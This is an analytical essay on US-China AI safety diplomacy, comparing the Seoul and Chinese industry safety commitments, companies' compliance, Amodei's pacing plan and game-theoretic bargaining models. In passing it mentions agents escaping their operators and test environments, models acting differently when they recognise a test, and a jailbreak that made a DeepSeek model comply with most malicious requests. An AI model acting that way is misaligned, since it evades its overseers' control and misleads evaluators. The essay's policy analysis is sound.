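The talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy are older and narrower. Former officials, officers and scholars have met since 2019 to discuss AI in war, and had held 13 rounds by 2026. The organisers have also worked on a shared glossary, since a phrase such as "human control" can lose its meaning in translation. Such private talks still depend on what the two governments will tolerate. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan said it "matters a lot" to have an official dialogue with Beijing's backing (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

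### Four texts side by side

The closest thing to a shared standard among developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at Seoul. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. In February 2025 two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined, as did the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies. Each signer promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework that stated when a severe risk would become "intolerable" and what the company would do at that point. In the extreme, the signers promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

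In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is guided by the industry ministry, published six commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. All three Chinese signers of the Seoul text also signed these commitments.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found similar promises and some identical wording, which suggests that the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul version. The main difference is the Seoul text's focus on red lines. Singer gives an economic explanation, that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive while it was trying to encourage AI. In July 2025 Chinese institutions issued an expanded version of the Chinese text, adding promises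 to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and to cooperate internationally.

Two other Chinese texts cover the dangers more fully. Technical Committee 260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It did so to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China. Version 2.0 followed a year later and gave more space to loss of control and to weapons. The second text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models.

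| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Chinese alliance's commitments, 2024 | Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | "Severe risks", which each company specifies | Poisoned data, leaks, weak infrastructure, bias, "uncontrollable elements" in agents | A broad catalogue, from faulty outputs to weapons misuse and loss of control | Misuse (cyber, biological, chemical), loss of control, accidents, systemic harm |
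| Thresholds | Each company sets the level it would find intolerable | Each company sets "realistic safety risk baselines" | Grades of risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use | "Yellow lines" as warnings, "red lines" as limits |
| Testing | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Expert attack tests before each release or update; reliability in fields such as health and finance | Recommends testing in development and use | Separate tests for each dangerous capability |
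| Outside checks | Independent evaluators and home governments, "as appropriate" | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | None required; the text is guidance | Recommends outside oversight of the developer |
| On a breach | A process fixed in advance; in the extreme, no development or release | Emergency response for infrastructure; no duty to stop a model | Recommends means for people to halt or take over a system | Suspend development or release |

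The Seoul commitments and the Shanghai framework both call for developers to look for dangerous capabilities, set a limit and stop at it. The Chinese companies' own commitments work differently. A developer could keep all of them and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, provided it had tested the model, described the model's limitations and protected its data.

Under the Seoul text, companies must give details they cannot publish to trusted parties, "including their respective home governments". OpenAI would therefore report to the US government and Zhipu to the Chinese government, and neither government would learn about the other's companies this way.

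Laws fill some of the gaps in the voluntary texts, though they differ by country. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A New York law taking effect in January 2027 will require them to do so within 72 hours. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful content and its misuse to the authorities, which is very different from reporting an agent that has escaped its operators. The incident channel agreed in September would depend on such reporting duties.

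### Who kept their promises

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty Seoul signers had published no proper framework, including all three Chinese signers. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, three of the other five had published nothing. These were the American company Inflection AI, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

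Little had changed by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the commitments but still had no framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially carried out their published frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had partly carried out theirs.

The Chinese signers did worse than the American ones, but nationality explains only part of the difference. Mistral, which is subject to the strictest AI law in the world, came last of the nine companies in the institute's ranking. The three failing grades went to two Western companies, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, and to DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-minus, which the panel of reviewers attributed largely to Chinese regulation and hardly at all to the companies' own efforts. These grades call for some caution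 because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and relies mostly on what companies make public, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly, though the panel does include a Chinese researcher, Yi Zeng of Renmin University.

Publishing a framework also fulfils only part of a company's commitment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Independent reviewers could help with this. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

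The leading Western companies have meanwhile weakened their most important promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to a red line, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public, so rewriting a framework is not in itself a breach. A company would be in breach if it released a model whose risk it could not keep below its own threshold, whatever its rivals were doing.

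The Chinese alliance's signers are harder to judge. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other companies published accounts of how they had carried out the commitments, but these accounts are self-reported, and the promises are so general that most large software companies could claim to meet them. These promises may still matter more than they appear to. Singer points out that an earlier pledge by the same alliance, drawn up in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

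### What each country's own documents have in common

Joint statements can overstate agreement because diplomats choose wording that both sides can accept. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding international declarations and reading documents written for each country's domestic audience. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and developers' reports on new models. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each addressed, using categories adapted from AGORA. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap in each category as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

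| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
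| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps concern ordinary product quality. The dangers that prompt governments to talk, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, are in the middle row because the two sides test for them differently. Chinese evaluators did test for hazardous chemicals, but they filed them under "content security" beside gambling and pornography, and checked whether a model produces forbidden text. American officials asked whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. Two laboratories could therefore both report that they had tested for chemical risk and have measured quite different things. In 2024 Technical Committee 260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard and removed the mention in a later draft.

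Overlap is weakest on topics that include "input controls", which cover limits on chips. A dialogue that began from common ground would therefore leave out chip limits, the subject on which Washington acts most forcefully.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend matching each topic to a forum. Governments would discuss testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would handle commercial product safety, but not national security. Industry groups that work on labelling AI-generated content would bring in Chinese companies, and unofficial dialogues would discuss newer ideas such as registering large models. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises one of the recommended forums, the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

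The study's main weakness is its age. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also reported no statistical measure of how often two of them labelled the same passage the same way. Since the study, Chinese authors have moved closer to the American approach of 2024, most clearly in the Shanghai framework's tests for dangerous capabilities, while the Trump administration has dropped much of the language that those tests resemble. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices suggests that testing is still open to discussion despite the change in language.

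James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks standards and guidelines are a more realistic subject than arms control, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control would need. At the same Brookings discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that engineers could start with how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that an agent cannot leave. Neither country has an accepted answer to these problems, so neither would have to give up its own standard.

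### Which came first, the standard or the seat

None of these forums admitted a rival because the rival had already adopted the forum's standard. Britain invited China to Bletchley because China was one of the two leading AI powers. The only text China brought was its own Global AI Governance Initiative, launched two weeks earlier. The scientists met at Ditchley five months before they wrote their red lines in Beijing, and the Brookings and Tsinghua groups talked for years before they had a glossary.

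The Seoul commitments came closest to setting a condition for taking part, since a company had to sign them to join, but signing was only a promise about the future. According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit. Zhipu joined without a safety framework and stayed on the list after missing the deadline. Signing the earlier Chinese commitments did not always lead to joining the Seoul list. MiniMax and 01.AI joined two months after signing them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed the same text and did not join.

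When organisers excluded a country, they did so for political reasons. The Dutch hosts left Russia out of the first military AI summit because of its war in Ukraine. Australia was a founding member of the network of safety institutes a year before it announced its own institute. China set up a body that it described as its counterpart to a safety institute, but remained outside the network. The network's members have not published a testing standard that China would have to meet to join, so nobody knows whether meeting one would get China admitted.

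## The case that common standards must come first

People who want standards first think talks will restrain nobody until developers share a practice that outsiders can check. They think developers in the United States and allied countries should adopt one now, before Beijing agrees to anything. They cannot claim that talks themselves require a common standard, because rivals have met many times without one.

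### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that, by his account, AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of control, could turn the whole internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down because models were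 too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check that the company does what it says, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
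2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as internal risk teams. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Agreements with China could begin with a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit"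 on recursive self-improvement might follow, but he thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

Amodei does not hold the strictest form of this view. He wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", which leaves room for talks with China before any standard exists. He also says that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and he wants tighter controls on chips, so part of his plan belongs to the case for security first. His argument for putting standards first is about verification, since he calls the evaluators the key step for checking any commitment to pace. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for domestic legislation.

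### The employees' letter

Amodei took his slogan from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that AI research may soon run largely by itself, that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted the letter and stressed that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now.

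The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to Simon Willison's weblog. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that put the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. None of the signers he names works for a Chinese company.

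The signers did not agree on what should come first. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness at home about training and the pace of progress, while also building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". The letter therefore supports Amodei's order of steps only loosely. Its signers do agree that a joint slowdown can't happen until someone has worked out how to define and check it.

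### What a slowdown would require

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published days after Amodei's essay, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment names three conditions for Amodei's plan. Developers must agree on what counts as "paced" research. They must then decide how to check that everyone complies. The American government must want the slowdown, remove the legal barriers to it, write the companies' agreement into law so that nobody can defect, and in time take it abroad.

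Leicht was pessimistic about the government's role. Trump had shown no interest, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people argue that the president could even use antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, to stop the companies from coordinating. Leicht added that if a single major developer stayed outside the agreement, almost as much risk would remain as before.

This is a serious gap in the plan because companies cannot negotiate with China on behalf of the United States. If Washington does not adopt their standard, no American official will raise it in talks with Beijing. A standard for testing models has a better chance than a limit on speed, since Bessent already wants the two governments to exchange testing practices.

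Even if Washington adopted a standard, its supporters would still have to explain how a practice that American companies follow at home helps with talks in Beijing. Neither Amodei nor the letter's signers explain this fully, but their case depends on four claims: that a standard gives rivals something definite to negotiate about, that outside checks show restraint can be proved, that a proposer who follows its own rule is harder to dismiss, and that shared practice gives engineers a common vocabulary.

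### Something definite to negotiate about

Diplomats need a specific rule to bargain over, such as a requirement that every developer test whether a model gives help with pathogens before releasing it, rather than a general wish for safe AI. The rule has to be exact enough that two laboratories following it would do the same thing.

The incident channel agreed in September lacks such a rule, since the two governments have published no definition of an incident. American law might supply one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to state whether an incident came from a model in internal use. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they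 see in using their models internally. If Congress passed the bill, American officials would have a definition to offer China and reports to pass on.

Some agreements, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, need no technical standard because everyone understands them without measuring anything. But most of what Amodei wants from China needs measurement. Even a simple-sounding ban on AI help with biological weapons requires a test that distinguishes real help from what anyone can find in a textbook.

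Pacing is further from a usable definition. Leicht asks whether it would mean limits on what models can do, on how companies allocate computing power, or on how they divide their resources between selling current models and building new ones. Fist and his colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make a more specific proposal, in which the government would set thresholds at which automated AI research probably poses severe risks. Once a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

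Company leaders have so far agreed more on the word "slowdown" than on a policy. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company could follow Musk's version and still improve its internal models at full speed, the danger that most worries Amodei. Google DeepMind's position is also unclear. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists its head, Demis Hassabis, among Amodei's supporters, but Outlook India reported that the company was not endorsing a slowdown.

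The employees' letter has a similar weakness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, objected to its phrase "emerging risks". He thinks readers will take it to mean agents that break out of their test environments, while many signers mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people with different fears sign. That is a fair defence of a petition, but negotiators would have to agree on what the phrase means before they could use the text.

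Critics also object that a standard is not shared with a rival that had no part in writing it. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed cooperation among democracies, argued that governance of such large risks "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It wants a United Nations process on verification, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting the standards.

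The Chinese industry alliance appears to have borrowed from the Seoul commitments, which suggests that a standard can spread to companies that had no part in writing it. But the alliance did not adopt their focus on red lines. Testing methods probably spread more easily than limits, because a laboratory can use a method without giving anything up. China would be more likely to accept a limit it had helped to set.

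### Proof that outsiders can check

Amodei's strongest argument is that if outside assessors can establish that a company held back, an American negotiator can offer China a tested way of checking as well as a promise. He wrote that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit such evaluators.

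The argument depends on evaluators who are free to report bad news. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would be. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. Pay is another problem, since Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and one who earns as much will probably depend on people who have invested in the company. Karpf expects the relationship between evaluators and the company to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

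Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, the evaluation organisation that Amodei names as an example. Gyges argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time.

These objections apply mainly to voluntary evaluators. Amodei asks governments to make the arrangement compulsory, which would address Karpf's point about enforcement, though not necessarily his point about pay. Leicht also mentions inspection by government agencies and mutual investigation by the companies. Mutual investigation would be better practice for an agreement with China, because competitors also have secrets to protect and reasons to doubt each other, but this would also make it the hardest to arrange.

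Even an honest evaluator can show only that a company that gave it access met its commitments. Beijing might suspect that the US government was running a secret project elsewhere, and would have little reason to trust a report by an American non-profit. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Domestic checks could help develop the tools for verification, but China would still need its own way of using them.

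### Promises that cost little

Research on treaties raises a further difficulty with evidence from kept promises. In the early 1990s some scholars observed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states may keep so many treaties because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements need more enforcement because states can gain more by cheating.

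A developer that already tests each new model for four weeks would always meet a three-week testing standard, so rivals would learn nothing about its self-control from its compliance. Under a six-month standard, it would lose customers every time a competitor released first, so rivals could learn much more from its compliance.

Many of the standards now on offer are closer to the three-week rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". The figure is a rough guess, meant to reassure Americans who fear that regulation would let China win. If it is right, American companies have little excuse for refusing the demands, but China would learn little from seeing them accepted. The Seoul commitments fit the pattern, since the leading Western companies published frameworks, which required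 little sacrifice, and then weakened the more demanding pledge to pause.

Supporters of shallow standards can reply that easy steps prepare for harder ones. A company that already reports incidents has staff who know how to write the reports, and a company that already admits evaluators does not have to argue about their badges and laptops in a crisis. Fist and his colleagues deliberately choose undemanding measures because they are not certain that pacing will ever be worthwhile. These are good reasons to begin with easy standards, but they do not show that companies or states that keep easy standards will keep hard ones. The proof that Amodei wants would have to come from a case in which an evaluator's finding delayed a model that the company badly wanted to release.

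### Following one's own rule

If a government proposes a rule that its own companies ignore, a rival can reply that those companies should follow it first. China could not say this if American developers already followed a common standard. At present it could, because American companies have weakened their pledges to pause and Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Alberto quotes Trump's answer as "whoever wins AI wins".

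Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a standard would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would be a deep commitment in the sense of the 1996 study. It would also give up some of the American lead before China had promised anything, which is why people who put security first reject it.

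Beijing's complaint in answer to Amodei is that the standard is a tool of containment, not that Americans are hypocrites. The Foreign Ministry called the American appeals for pacing "fearmongering". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage that Alberto quotes. American companies could follow the standard perfectly without weakening this complaint.

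The complaint has some basis in what Amodei and his company have written. His plan combines common standards for democracies with chip restrictions on China and measures against the distillation of American models. Anthropic wrote in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and can "shape the rules and norms" for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". A Chinese official reading all this will find it hard to separate the safety standard from the effort to stay ahead. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

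Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects the current state of relations, and that its position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, but Beijing would then have changed its mind because of evidence from China's own laboratories, and the American example would have mattered less. The United States could also make the standard look less like containment by keeping it separate from chip policy, for instance by letting Chinese laboratories compare test results without first settling any dispute over exports.

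Some Americans think China's agreement may not be necessary. The newsletter post *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might slow frontier AI development everywhere if foreign developers depend heavily on what American models make public. The post acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. If the idea is right, common standards among American companies would still be useful, but as a substitute for agreement with China.

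### A common vocabulary

The last and most modest claim is that engineers who run the same tests learn to use words such as "dangerous capability" in the same way, and can then explain them to negotiators. The mismatch between Chinese and American tests for hazardous chemicals illustrates what happens without a shared vocabulary.

A vocabulary that Western engineers develop among themselves is less certain to reach Chinese engineers, because China is outside the network of AI safety institutes. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary does involve both sides, but it grew out of years of talks, so in this case contact seems to have come before the common standard.

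Publishing test methods can partly replace direct contact between laboratories, however. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote tests much like the American ones, probably by drawing on methods that Western developers and researchers had published. If an American standard described its test for biological risk in full, a Chinese laboratory could repeat most of the test without an invitation, but some of the questions in such a test are dangerous to publish.

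## The case that security must come first

People who put security first expect that engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could run identical tests for biological risk while their governments still refused to limit anything. They think a government accepts a limit on its AI only when breaking the limit would leave it worse off than keeping it, and when it believes the same is true of its rival. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

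People who hold this view disagree about where the pressure should come from, and their proposals conflict at important points. Anthropic and Amodei want democracies to protect their lead and negotiate from it. The academics Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want the United States to threaten to throttle China unless both countries slow down together. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

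### Why rivals hold out for better terms

The best theoretical support for this view comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Earlier scholars had argued that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce agreements by retaliating against violations. A state that values its own spy satellites, for example, leaves the other side's alone. These scholars called the weight states give to later dealings the "shadow of the future", and thought a longer shadow made cooperation more likely.

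In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce one, and they rarely prefer the same one. His model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, two states know of two possible deals, and each waits for the other to give in, though both are worse off without a deal. In the enforcement phase, each can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating.

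A pacing deal between a leader and a follower fits this model well. Suppose Washington and Beijing both think that slowing down together is better than racing. Under one deal, both slow by the same amount and the United States stays ahead. Under another, both stop at the same level of capability, so China catches up. Each government prefers either deal to none, but Washington prefers the first and Beijing the second.

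Fearon shows that a deal will hold if this condition is true for both states:

r × Δ ≤ ln [(a + c) / (a − v)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts future benefits, and Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. The yearly gain from cheating is a, the yearly loss from having no cooperation is c, and the state's yearly benefit from the deal is v. The two states' benefits add up to 1.

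Much depends on how much a country could gain by cheating on a pacing deal, because the advantage might be decisive. Suppose the deal is equal, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and failure would harm each side as much as the deal benefits it. If a year of cheating brought ten times the deal's total yearly benefit, the deal would hold only if the other side could respond within about a year. If it brought fifty times that benefit, the other side would have about ten weeks. This is why people who put security first care so much about verification. Uneven deals are harder to enforce, since the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, unless it would be much worse off with no deal.

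Caring about the future makes the condition easier to meet, because r is smaller. But it also makes each side more patient in the bargaining phase, since the better deal will go on paying for longer. When neither side gives in at once, the average wait for agreement in Fearon's model is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of waiting. In one of his examples, winning the dispute leaves a state about 20 per cent better off than losing it, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average wait is then one year. If they discounted it by only 5 per cent, it would be two.

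Governments that expect AI to settle the balance of power for decades should therefore bargain very hard over pacing. When neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting, the one that loses less holds out longer and tends to get the better deal. The three proposals can be seen as ways of changing what each state stands to lose. A protected lead reduces what the United States loses by waiting, throttling increases what China loses by waiting, and a threat of sabotage increases what both lose by racing.

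Fearon's model allows only two deals, and he acknowledged that theory makes no clear prediction about delay when states can offer many compromises. The model also holds costs fixed while the states wait, whereas in AI the gap between leader and follower can change within months.

### Negotiating from a protected lead

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a coalition of democracies that would build AI according to common values. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would try to draw in other countries by making membership more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

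*2028* (2026), a paper his company, Anthropic, had published a month earlier, connects this strategy to talks with China. It sets the goal of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and holds that prospects for engagement on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. It also argues that a large lead would give Washington leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

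Anthropic also thinks that who leads in AI directly affects safety. By its account, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these figures describe current practice and do not show that falling further behind would make Chinese laboratories more careful.

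The main objection is that Beijing may see the measures that protect the lead as evidence that Washington wants dominance. Amodei's own essay makes that reading easy by comparing a nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese planner who believed the comparison could hardly sign a deal that kept China behind. He would also have to trust the United States not to use its greater strength later. Fearon treats the inability to make such a promise believable as a separate obstacle from bargaining over terms.

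American policy has also sought "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), which also reports that Chinese leaders fear American models could attack their networks, much as Americans fear Chinese use of the same models. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and the Soviets took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

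Beijing complained that the call for pacing was a tool of containment, which fits this objection. China Daily, a state newspaper, also described the call as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

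Supporters of a protected lead reply that Amodei's coalition would be open to countries that are not natural allies, provided they met its standards, and that every member would keep authority over its own affairs. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its big programmes for chip independence years before the American controls, so restraint by Washington might not have changed China's aims. Anthropic's reply is stronger, because the coalition is open to China only in principle. Members must reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already practises, and Amodei writes that the coalition would put democracies in a position "to contain and outcompete" regimes that refuse to change.

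It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough to start negotiating. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer. Qian thinks the desired gap depends less on measurements than on fear of China. If so, the goal of getting ahead first may become a permanent reason not to slow down.

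### Threatening to throttle

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Goldstein for the legal website Lawfare, Salib (2026) accepts that China will not agree to stay second for ever, a point the lead strategy has trouble with. They argue that the United States must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal, which their subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

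The threat addresses a real problem, which is that if American companies slow down on their own, China can most easily respond by welcoming the slowdown and keeping going. Beijing has a reason to slow down only if refusing would leave it worse off than a mutual deal. The obvious way to make refusal worse is to restrict China's supply of American computing power. Chinese officials say in public that China has no interest in American chips, but analysts admit in private that Chinese AI firms would suffer greatly without them, according to the Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Chinese policy experts also expect that if American politicians slow their own companies, they will impose matching curbs on China.

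A threat of this kind works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out and that Washington would stop if China agreed to pace its AI development. Recent American policy gives Beijing grounds to doubt both.

Beijing can doubt that Washington would carry out the threat because the Trump administration has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved the more capable H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person to drop an earlier ban, arguing that America gains when China depends on its chips (Phenomenal World, 2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested against the reversal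 in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, calling it "a strategic misstep".

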